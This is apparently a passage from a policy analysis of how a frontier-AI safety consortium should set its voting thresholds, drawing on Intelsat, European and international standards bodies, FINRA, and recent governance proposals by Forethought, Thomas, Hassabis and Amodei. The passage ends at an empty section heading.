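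It is harder to tell whether the threshold caused the agreement. COMSAT may have offered better terms because it needed other members' votes. The others may equally have gone along with COMSAT because they had no satellites of their own and nothing important could pass without it. The evidence of unanimity also comes from the years when the United States had a veto, so we can infer little from it about how often members used their blocking power after 1973. The later rules lasted until privatisation in 2001. Forethought attributes the privatisation to competition from cables and other satellites and to the end of the Cold War, and does not list deadlock on the Board as a reason.

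Intelsat is a weaker guide to how competing companies would behave. Its investors mostly served separate national markets and were customers of the same network. If Britain's post office gained from a new satellite, Germany's usually did too. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, so a rule that delays one firm's model for a month may benefit another. Developers would therefore have more reason to trade votes and to vote against a rival's proposal whatever its merits.

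Intelsat's voting weights also had a practical basis that an AI consortium would lack. Investors that used the satellites more paid more of the costs, and Intelsat could measure use from its own traffic. AI developers share no network from which to measure use. A treaty between governments supported Intelsat's rules, and a member that left still had to pay its share of existing commitments. Nothing published about the Standards Authority for Frontier AI describes an equivalent.

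### Forethought's Intelsat for AI

Forethought has used Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Governments would own the project and companies would build AI under contract, which makes it different from a safety consortium. Forethought's 2025 report argued that weighted votes with supermajorities could leave the United States in primary control while giving its allies real influence, but did not propose vote shares.

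Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a voting structure, but warns that many of the details are probably wrong. The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would follow ownership. The United States would own 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would receive 10 per cent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies could invest but not vote.

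A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), so the United States would have to persuade five other founders. These decisions include which goals and limits to build into the AI, when to deploy it, and whether to release its weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy.

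Forethought's proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. The United States could block a decision alone, because the other members would have at most 48 per cent of the votes. Four of the smaller founders could also block one together, because only five founders would be left in favour. The proposal is therefore closer to Intelsat's interim rules than to those of 1973, which let a proposal pass with all but three in favour, whatever their share of the votes. If Forethought's rule required either two-thirds of the votes or six founders, instead of both, it would be closer to the 1973 rules, and six founders could overrule the United States.

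Company investment could further weaken the limit on American power. The proposal does not specify whether the two-thirds is of all ownership or only of voting shares. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, and would reach two-thirds alone. Only the need for six founders would then restrain it, and the draft treaty in the appendix to Forethought's proposal omits that condition.

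Forethought proposes technical safeguards in addition to votes. Every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allowed it, the founders would each keep part of the encrypted model weights, which they could unlock only if two-thirds of them agreed. These measures address the risk, which Intelsat scarcely faced, that a dominant member in control of very powerful AI might stop obeying the rules.

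The proposal does not cover competing companies that vote on safety standards. In such a consortium, its voting rule would stop the largest developer from imposing major standards but would leave it with a veto, and the case for a coalition threshold requires preventing both.

### CEN and CENELEC

CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards, use rules much closer to the Council's. CENELEC covers electrical technology, and CEN covers most other fields. Their members are national standards organisations from 34 countries, and each member must normally adopt an approved standard at home.

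Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations* (2026), CEN requires 55 per cent of the votes cast, from countries with at least 65 per cent of the population of all those voting. These figures match the Council's so closely that CEN almost certainly took them from there, although CEN ignores abstentions. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71 per cent of weighted votes. Its weights range from 29 for the largest countries to three for Malta and Iceland, much like those the Council used before 2014.

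Neither body sets a minimum number of opponents. On CEN's 2026 population figures, five groups of three members exceed 35 per cent, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom with 35.2 per cent. Whether three members can block a standard depends on a second count, which covers only members from the European Economic Area (EEA) of EU states and a few close partners.

For most standards, CEN uses the second count if the first fails, and adopts the standard if it passes. Opponents therefore need enough weight in both counts to block it. If everyone votes, no three members have enough. Türkiye and the United Kingdom are not included in the second count, and Germany, France and Italy, the largest EEA members, have only 33.6 per cent in the first. But if Türkiye did not vote, those three would have 38.9 per cent in the first count and could block the standard. A standard that passes only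 the second count binds only the EEA members and any others that voted for it.

The European Commission can also ask for a standard, often to support an EU law. For decisions on this work launched since 10 July 2023, CEN-CENELEC (2023) have used a different procedure, which gives EEA members the final word. A standard passes if they approve it. If they reject it but the full membership approves, the technical committee should discuss the disagreement within two weeks and refer it to a higher board, as CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* explains. If the board can't reach consensus, a weighted vote of the EEA members decides.

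Germany, France and Italy have 46 per cent of the EEA members' population, which is enough in CEN to stop a requested standard that every other member supports. On CEN's 2026 figures, 19 groups of three members can do this. A clause like the Council's, which requires at least four members to block a decision, would prevent it.

CENELEC's voting weights instead mean that blocking a requested standard takes at least four members. A block needs more than 29 per cent of the EEA members' weighted votes, or at least 97 of 333 if all of them vote. The three largest members have 29 each, 87 in total, so they need a fourth with at least ten. This protection depends on the weights staying the same. CENELEC's are fixed in an annex, but weights based on AI developers' revenue would keep changing.

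## The case for requiring the largest developer's consent

Opponents of a coalition threshold argue that the largest member of a voluntary consortium should keep the power to block a standard alone, because a standard achieves little unless the firms that matter adopt it. Suppose Alder's consortium has a four-member clause, and the six smaller developers use it to require thirty days of outside testing over Alder's objection. Alder can still release its model in a fortnight, or resign from the consortium. The standard then covers six developers with 45 per cent of the revenue, but not the one with the most customers. The six also have to wait a month before each release while their strongest competitor does not, so each has a reason to abandon the standard. A shorter test that Alder accepted might do more for safety.

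The argument depends on how easily the loser of a vote can walk away. A government that loses a vote in the Council of the European Union must still obey the law unless it leaves the Union. The United States could stay out of the International Seabed Authority. A consortium of companies with no government above it looks more like the Seabed Authority.

### How standards bodies handle objections

Most international standards are voluntary too, so the bodies that write them have had to decide how much agreement they need. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) now share one set of procedures, which ISO (2026) announced would take effect on 5 October 2026. A committee first looks for consensus, which ISO/IEC (2026) define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part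 of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed. Sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", though the objector can appeal.

The national members then vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (the countries that take an active part in the committee) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and votes against without technical comments don't count. A draft that needs technical changes after this vote normally goes to a second one under the same conditions.

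The limit on opposition is often the stricter condition. If only the 24 participating members vote, a draft passes by 18 to 6 but fails by 17 to 7, even with 71 per cent in favour. The two-thirds condition matters only when other countries also vote. If twelve other countries vote for the draft, it can pass with the participating members split 16 to 8, because the eight opponents are only 22 per cent of the 36 votes.

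Under the ISO rule, no country can block a draft alone once four participating members have cast valid votes. If Alder's consortium used the same rule and gave each of its seven members one vote, Alder would need one ally to block a draft, since two opponents make up 29 per cent of the vote. The rule therefore lets a small coalition block a draft, but it does not require the strongest member's consent. Alder would also have to give technical reasons for its vote. A planned release would not qualify, but a company with Alder's expertise could probably find a reason that did.

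ISO and IEC also check for willing participants before work begins. A new project needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least four of them must commit experts to it, or five in committees with 17 or more participating members. A committee can ask for an exemption if very few countries have the relevant industry or knowledge, which may well be true of frontier AI. But a company has no vote and must persuade its country's national body, so these rules are only indirect evidence of what a dominant company would accept.

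The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards, tries not to vote. It has no formal membership, so nobody could say who was entitled to a vote. Its working groups look for "rough consensus", which *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains as a way of dealing with objections. The chair asks whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why. The group must consider and answer each objection, but it can go ahead without satisfying the objector. Resnick points out that full consensus would allow "a single intransigent person" to stop the work.

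The number of people on each side does not determine whether there is consensus. In one of Resnick's examples, a hundred participants support a protocol and a few object that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the objection, there is no consensus. In another, an engineer whose algorithm the group has rejected recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to demand it. If the recruits can't respond to the group's reasons, the chair may declare rough consensus against them. Under the IETF's older rules, 51 per cent was not enough and 99 per cent was "better than rough". In November 2025, IETF participants discussed a revision that drops both figures and refers to Resnick's document instead (IETF, 2025).

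*Making Decisions in the IETF* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026), a newer draft proposal that the IETF has not adopted, comes closer to the argument for consent. It would let a chair consider whether the people who would have to implement a technical proposal are interested in it. If Alder showed no interest in a testing standard, the chair could count that against the proposal. But the chair would give Alder's objections no extra weight for coming from Alder, and its reluctance would matter only as a sign that the standard might go unused.

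This approach gives a lot of power to whoever judges the objections. *Measuring social consensus* (Flater, 2024) cites a case study of a Swedish committee working on ISO information security standards, where most participants were silent and a small group of active members decided when resistance was too strong to override. A chair on loan from Alder could easily find that the group had answered everyone's objections except Alder's. Developers who disagree about how much risk to accept also can't settle the dispute by building something and seeing whether it works, as engineers often can.

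ISO and the IETF both depend on voluntary adoption, and neither gives its strongest participant a veto. This is evidence that voluntary standards can work without one, but it does not show that a developer would accept being outvoted on a rule that delayed its most valuable product.

### Vetoes in two proposals for governing AI

Aarne and Petrie (2025) make the fear of losing such votes central to *Part III* of a series on hardware that could enforce rules about what AI chips do. Governments would agree on the rules and update them as the technology changed. Aarne and Petrie consider two ways to approve an update. It could require the signature of every member of a small group of major states, which would give each a veto, or it could require k out of n votes, with some states perhaps holding more votes than others.

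Aarne and Petrie object to voting because a majority could turn the rules against one state. It could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses, perhaps because of a political quarrel or to force a leading AI country to share its technology. To be safe, a state needs enough votes to block an update alone. If an update needs k of n votes, the state must hold more than n − k. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, but this would leave the others with exactly the k votes they need.) With a threshold of 67 votes out of 100, a state would want at least 34. Aarne and Petrie conclude that major states would probably bargain for a veto in practice, whatever the formal system.

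Aarne and Petrie add that states might still accept a supermajority if each was unsure enough whether it would be the one outvoted. This could apply to the founders of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, because the lead in revenue passed from OpenAI to Anthropic within months. A founder that expected to stay ahead would have less reason to risk being outvoted. Aarne and Petrie reason from incentives and do not study any negotiations, but the American concession at Intelsat, made when COMSAT expected its share to fall, fits their account fairly well.

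*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would give each leading power an outright veto. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. Each member could also veto decisions by a separate technical body. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that no agreement is viable without both countries, and that keeping the Council small makes the treaty easier to change.

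The draft tries to limit the delay this could cause. When waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the limits on computing power for training, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The draft does not specify whether a Council member could veto the change before then. If members could not, a similar rule in Alder's consortium would let the staff require an urgent test covering a release Alder had planned in two weeks. Alder could end the requirement after a month, but by then the testers would have seen the model.

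The effect of a veto depends on what happens when members disagree. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations from the start, so if China vetoed a change to that limit, the ban would continue. A new consortium, by contrast, has no standards, so a member that vetoes its first proposal leaves it without any.

Aarne and Petrie's system would be stricter still. Each set of rules would expire after a fixed period, such as three months, and chips without an update would lock down. Any state could then threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. To prevent this, they would let a fraction of the signatories, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. But in a group of three, two states could still refuse an extension until the third gave in to their demands. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could secretly extend the old rules for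 some of its own data centres after agreeing to stricter ones.

A safety consortium could borrow the general idea by writing a strict interim standard into its founding agreement, to stay in force until members replaced it. If Alder vetoed a replacement, the interim standard would still apply. But Alder would have to accept that standard before joining, so the hard bargaining would only happen earlier. Both proposals also rely on governments' ability to control chips, which no private consortium could match.

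### Meta and the Open Secure AI Alliance

In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg declined to sign Meta up to a proposal for leading developers to coordinate the pace of AI development. According to *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026), his reasons were liability and competition, and they resemble the arguments in an antitrust suit that four consumers filed that week against four of Meta's rivals. Microsoft had not publicly accepted the proposal either, but Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, defended regulation and praised standards bodies that involve industry, the public and Congress. A company that stays out of one joint effort may therefore still support another.

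Meta's refusal is evidence that a large developer will stay out of a joint effort it dislikes. It is weaker evidence that a developer would leave a consortium after losing a vote, because Meta never joined and nobody outvoted it. Slowing down development is also a much larger demand than testing a model before release. Meta does belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are free to ignore its advice. This fits the exit argument, but one company's choices can't establish it.

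A veto also probably would not have changed Zuckerberg's mind. A company that fears legal liability for coordinating with competitors will fear it under any voting rule. A guaranteed veto helps only with members who mainly worry that others will impose something on them.

A developer that left the consortium would have more bargaining power if it could join a rival forum. One possibility is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which launched on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen members. It had more than 120 by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined by then. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of the alliance's first proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Linux Foundation published for comment.

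SAFE would give organisations a confidential way to report AI security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. The Alliance would analyse the reports, warn anyone affected and point out safeguards that kept failing. Its members have also contributed software, including a Microsoft toolkit for identifying risks in AI systems and an Amazon language for writing access rules.

The Authority also plans to write rules on incident reporting, so it could compete with the Alliance in that area. A developer that found the Authority's rules too demanding could report to the Alliance and still claim to follow an industry standard. But the Alliance was at most a partial substitute for the Authority, because SAFE was only a proposal in August and did not cover testing before release or the accreditation of auditors.

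It also seems better suited to companies outside the Authority than to a founder that had just lost a vote. Alder would be giving up one of seven seats for one of more than 120, in a body whose agenda other companies had already begun to set. Companies can also belong to more than one body, as Amazon and Microsoft do with the Alliance and the Frontier Model Forum. A dominant developer could more easily leave and publish its own standard. Customers would notice because of its size, and it wouldn't have to persuade anyone.

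### What a veto does to the standard

Even if a veto keeps Alder in the consortium, the rules that can pass may be too weak to make the consortium worth joining. Suppose the six smaller developers would accept at most 30, 30, 25, 20, 20 and 15 days of outside testing, and Alder would accept at most three. Each votes for any period up to its maximum and against anything longer. If Alder has a veto, the longest period that can pass is three days. With a four-member clause, it is 20 days, because only Alder and the firm with a 15-day limit would oppose that. Four members, including Alder, would oppose 25 days and could block it.

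The consortium would then choose between three days of testing for all seven developers and 20 days for however many stayed. If Alder complied after losing, the four-member clause would be much better. If Alder left, the other six might still test for longer, but only for as long as they could tolerate falling behind.

Aarne and Petrie recognise this cost in their own preferred system. When every signatory must approve a new rule, the signatory most willing to accept risk largely determines how much risk the whole system allows. Adding signatories usually makes this worse, because a larger group is more likely to include one with a very high tolerance for risk. It also makes agreement slower. A consortium that required only Alder's consent would avoid the problems caused by adding signatories, but its standards would depend heavily on how cautious Alder is.

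A veto can even be used to impose a standard. Flater, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that unanimity gives "a defender of the status quo" the power of a dictator. Anyone who can cancel a group's decisions can also keep cancelling them until the group makes the one they want. Alder could not pass a rule requiring its own testing platform, but it could reject every other platform until its rivals gave in. This would work only if the rivals needed a standard more than Alder did, which is likely if their customers trust them less.

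Flater also discusses a compromise he calls unanimity minus a constant, under which a proposal passes despite a fixed number of dissenters. He found no definitive example of its use, but Intelsat's 1973 voting rule appears to be one.

### What could make leaving costly

The threat to leave is much weaker if the member would lose something by leaving. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, only member states could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision, and countries outside could face sanctions and visa bans. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state. Their plan is untested, and it depends on powers that companies lack.

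Customers have a milder version of this power. A bank could refuse to buy any model that had not passed the consortium's tests, which would cost Alder sales if it stopped testing. Visa, BlackRock and Capital One have joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which shows that some large financial companies take an interest in AI security, but not that they would give up a better model because its developer had left a consortium. Customers may have the least influence over the developer that most needs restraining, because its products are the hardest to replace.

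Insurers could charge more to cover damage caused by untested models, or refuse to cover it. That would matter most to small developers and to businesses that use the models. A company with Alder's revenue might bear the losses itself, unless its customers needed insurance and could not get it for Alder's products.

Law could change the calculation more directly. A company that follows a European standard written at the Commission's request can generally presume that it meets the matching legal requirements. If governments treated the consortium's standards similarly, Alder would have a reason to follow them whether or not it was a member. If it resigned, it would lose its vote on the rules but still face them. A dominant developer would then want to stay even without a veto, which would reverse the exit argument. However, the founders of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI plan to start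 without government oversight.

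## The case for taking the vote away from companies

When only AI developers vote, no threshold can block a weak standard that all of them want. Some critics of self-regulation therefore conclude that people with no stake in any developer should hold most of the votes.

The argument for taking the vote away from companies assumes that developers mostly want the same thing, which is only partly true. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that any given rule burdens some firms more than others, so some developer will always gain when a regulator enforces it. But Thomas expects that an industry body under no pressure would write one set of rules that met its legal duties and then stop. Firms may welcome enforcement against a rival and still agree that no new rules are needed.

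### How FINRA divides its board

FINRA, the American brokerage regulator, gives the firms it regulates a minority of the seats on its board. Its 12 public governors have no material business tie to those firms, and its 10 industry governors must have a current or recent association with one of them.

The industry pays for FINRA, and membership is compulsory. FINRA's rules bind its members with the force of law. A firm can appeal a decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and then to a federal court. The SEC can also cancel FINRA's rules, add to them or delete parts of them.

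If all 22 of these governors vote and a proposal needs a simple majority, it takes 12 votes to pass. The public governors can pass a proposal on their own only if they all agree. The industry governors need two public governors to pass a proposal but only one to block it, because a vote of 11 to 11 fails. A margin of two seats is therefore better at stopping the industry from imposing a rule than at stopping it from vetoing one.

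*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects several critics' complaints that FINRA is too lenient despite its public majority. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of serving the brokerages that fund it, not investors. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, said that some larger firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could warn investors about high-risk firms by labelling them "restricted", it labelled none, though the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify.

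SLCG advises securities litigation firms, which may give it a reason to look for lax regulation. The complaints also concern fines and labels, not votes, and none compares FINRA with a body that companies control outright. They suggest that an independent majority does not guarantee strict enforcement, but they can't show whether FINRA would be worse without one.

### The board Hassabis described

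Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposed a similar body for AI under federal oversight. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would first write its tests in consultation with developers and later create secret ones of its own, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the risks became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown.

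Hassabis wrote that the board of his proposed AI watchdog should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, which drew on an interview, described a board with an independent majority. Winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, would sit with other experts and representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Hassabis did not say how many seats each group would have or who would fill them.

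A board like this would end any single developer's power to impose or veto a standard, if its experts were independent. Independence could be hard to arrange, because leading AI researchers may well have worked for a developer, advised one or accepted its funding. Thomas also doubts that the board needs eminent scientists. Technical staff would draft the rules, so the governors would mainly need judgement, political skill and experience of supervising people who resist it.

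Hassabis's rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called his idea thoughtful, and David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, preferred it to direct government regulation, as Kahn reported. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory. That condition matters for any independent board because, as long as review is voluntary, Alder can stop submitting its models even if the independents can outvote it.

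The Standards Authority for Frontier AI has no government supervisor that could make review compulsory, and Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, doubts that it will get one while Congress is deadlocked.

### Thomas's design

Mark Thomas, who studied AI governance at Harvard Law School, published a much more detailed design in Lawfare two weeks after Hassabis's essay. Membership would be compulsory for developers of any model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, but foreign firms would have to obey the rules without a vote. A government supervisor would update this threshold, because if the members did so, the established ones could set it to suit their own interests.

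Developers would elect the industry governors together instead of each appointing one. Alder would then have no guaranteed seat, and a governor who pushed Alder's testing platform would risk losing the other firms' support at the next election. The protection depends on the voting rules, which Thomas leaves open. If votes were allotted by revenue, Alder's 55 per cent share would let it choose every industry governor. If each firm had one vote for each seat, any four of the seven firms could fill every seat. Thomas would allow each founder its own seat at first, if politics required it, but would have the law require elections once membership passed a set size.

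Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. This would also weaken blocs. If Alphabet's investment led Google's and Anthropic's governors to vote together, for instance, they would still be only two people on a board of a dozen or so. The choice between two and three matters more than it seems. Suppose there are five industry governors and a proposal needs a simple majority. With seven independents, the industry governors can block a proposal by winning over one of them. With eight, they need two. (They need two to pass a proposal of their own in either case.)

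The next safeguard is the process for choosing independent governors. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each candidate, who would then need separate majorities among the industry governors and the sitting independents. The supervisor could veto the choice. Alder would have to persuade other governors before it could place a friend on the board or keep a critic off it. The first independents could not be chosen this way, so the law would have to name them or set up a selection committee.

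The double approval is meant to produce independents whom the industry respects, but it also gives the industry a joint veto over the people who will judge it. Three of the five industry governors could reject one strict candidate after another. If two of the seven independents left and nobody replaced them, each side would have five votes. Thomas proposes staggered terms of more than four years, which would slow the loss of independents. Letting governors stay until a successor took over would remove most of the industry's incentive to block candidates.

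None of these steps would make a reluctant board write a rule. Thomas would therefore let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject, due by a legal deadline, and write the rule itself if the body's answer was inadequate. Existing agencies have parts of this power. The federal energy regulator can order the electricity industry's reliability body to propose a standard, but can't impose consequences if the proposal is poor. The SEC can edit the rules of the bodies it supervises.

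This backstop makes blocking riskier for a developer, because the supervisor might impose a stricter rule than the one Alder vetoed. The same threat applies when all seven developers would rather have no rule, a problem that no voting threshold among them can fix. Thomas would also restrict the supervisor by limiting the subjects on which it could edit rules, requiring it to take public comment on its requests and give reasons for its decisions, and letting courts settle disputes.

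The money would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers, so Alder could not threaten to withhold a large share of the budget. Funders and developers would not be fully separate, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft provide computing power and also develop models. But the law would set a minimum and maximum for the levy, so none of them could cut off the body's funding.

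Most of this needs an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust law. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy from developers that did not meet the approved standards, though a developer with few government customers could ignore that.

### Who counts as independent, and who pays

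Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) accept that a body modelled on FINRA could be reasonable but doubt that the make-up of its board will keep it independent. They make this argument in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute.

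Their first concern is "composition drift", in which the public members of a board acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of public priorities. This can happen even if the number of independent seats stays the same. A professor might join the board with no ties to any developer, and two years later Alder might donate computing power to her department. FINRA's test covers material business relationships, and someone would have to decide whether a donation is one. The Authority could face a similar question early over Paul Christiano's seat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

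Industry funding is another weakness. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to credit-rating agencies taking fees from the companies whose debt they rated, which damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits best if each developer pays for the evaluation of its own model and can choose among evaluators, because an evaluator that is too strict then loses customers. A compulsory levy like Thomas's avoids that incentive, though the body would still depend on a prosperous AI industry for its income.

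Access to models may be the hardest problem. Companies now decide whether to let outsiders test a model, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. An independent board could vote unanimously to investigate Alder's next model and still learn nothing if Alder refused to hand it over. Nguyen and colleagues want any agreement to tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including access to systems that developers use only internally, so that a company can't quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

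Their main remedy is to separate three jobs and pay for each differently:

- Writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested" would rely entirely on money from outside the industry.
- AI companies would pay for shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that develops benchmarks.
- Institutions with a record of public-interest work would evaluate the models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing the research organisation RAND, which can handle classified work, with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

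With this separation, a company could no longer control the result by capturing one part of the system. If Alder paid for most of the testing equipment, it would still have no say over what counted as a pass. An evaluator it had won over would still have to apply a specification that someone else had written. But equipment limits what anyone can measure, so the company that pays for it could influence the tests without changing the specification.

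Nguyen and colleagues don't name a source for the neutral funding. Thomas prefers a levy because he considers congressional funding unstable, and estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. Writing specifications takes fewer engineers and much less computing power than running evaluations, so governments or foundations could more plausibly pay for the specifications alone. The people writing them would still need to know how the newest models behave, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers.

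### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

Some people think no industry body should make the final decision, however independent its board. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued for a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from the start to block a model's release. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* contrasted this with Hassabis's proposal, whose first stage would be voluntary.

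On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined five elements of a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside developers, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to control the pace of the most advanced models. He rejected a general pause as neither possible nor desirable. According to Parekh's summary of the plan in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release. An agency would also set capability thresholds that a model could not pass without matching safeguards. The evaluators inside developers would work much like bank examiners, with an employee's access.

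*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days on its own, as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The difference between 14 days and 60 is some evidence for Amodei's view that only a law can make everyone comply, since a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals.

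A law would also solve the exit problem, because Alder could escape it only by giving up the American market. On the same day, OpenAI published its own plan for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, but Parekh notes that OpenAI named no role for government.

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small, specialised models cannot. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that he also complained that a proposed threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations is about a hundredth of what the leading models use.

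The strength of this objection depends on which companies would be covered. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework Anthropic published in June combined the same threshold with a financial test. It applied only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. Most startups would therefore be exempt, however much computing power they used. In October, Sacks objected to a later draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, because he thought it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. But in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. Part of the dispute is therefore about which companies to cover, and legislators could settle that without giving up the plan.

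Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the suspicion that developers exaggerate the danger in order to shut out competitors. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This is good evidence that companies did not invent the concern, but it does not answer the point about fixed costs, because a rule can favour large firms even if the people who wrote it sincerely believe in it.

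Fixed costs are also a poor reason to prefer an industry body. Hassabis's body could require the same tests at the same expense, and its largest members would have a say in designing them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks's own alternative is product liability, under which developers pay for the harm their products cause. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Liability does not require a committee to agree on a standard first, but it is a weak deterrent against a disaster that costs more than the developer is worth.

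A more serious difficulty is that the government can itself act as a dominant member. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas expects any supervisor to follow the politics of the party in power. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, then lifted them after informal negotiations. Austin reports that President Trump later threatened developers with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI down. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Thomas relies instead on a private board whose members the president can't dismiss.

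### What is left for a blocking minority

On a board of seven independent and five industry governors, where everyone has one vote and a simple majority decides, it takes six people to block a proposal. A clause requiring at least four opponents to block one would therefore never change a result. It would matter only if a proposal needed at least ten of the 12 votes, because three opponents could then block it.

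The adoption threshold matters much more. If the founders required two-thirds of the votes, or eight of 12, the five industry governors could block any proposal by voting together. Adding an eighth independent would not help, because two-thirds of 13 rounds up to nine votes. A developer could present the higher threshold as a precaution against hasty rules, but it would restore the veto that the independent majority was supposed to remove.

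Developers would also keep some power whenever the independents disagreed. If the seven independents split four to three in favour of a proposal, the proposal would need the votes of three of the five industry governors to pass. Alder could then decide the outcome if it controlled three of them. A coalition threshold would be useful in the election of those governors. The rules could require each candidate to win votes from at least three developers that had not invested in one another, so that neither Alder nor its bloc could fill the seats alone.

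A blocking minority could also keep a right to delay decisions. Independent governors may approve a test that doesn't work, and the developers' engineers would probably be the first to notice. If four developers objected on technical grounds, the board could be required to reconsider within a fixed period and publish an answer before voting again. This would resemble the Council of the European Union's rule for minorities that are nearly large enough to block. Alder could not trigger the delay alone to protect a release date, and the independent governors would still make the final decision.

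If a government agency made the rules, developers would have no votes on them, and a coalition threshold could apply only to their joint advice or to voluntary standards that went further than the law. Thomas's plan might instead begin with one seat for each founder. If the independents had not yet taken their seats, the voting rule among the companies would be the body's main internal protection against its strongest member.

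## Which thresholds prevent both a veto and an imposed standard

If companies keep the votes, the simplest rule gives each of them one vote. The founders then have to decide how many votes a proposal needs. A bloc may be able to impose standards on the other companies if that number is low, or veto standards the others want if it is high. The size of the bloc determines whether any number prevents both.

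### Equal votes

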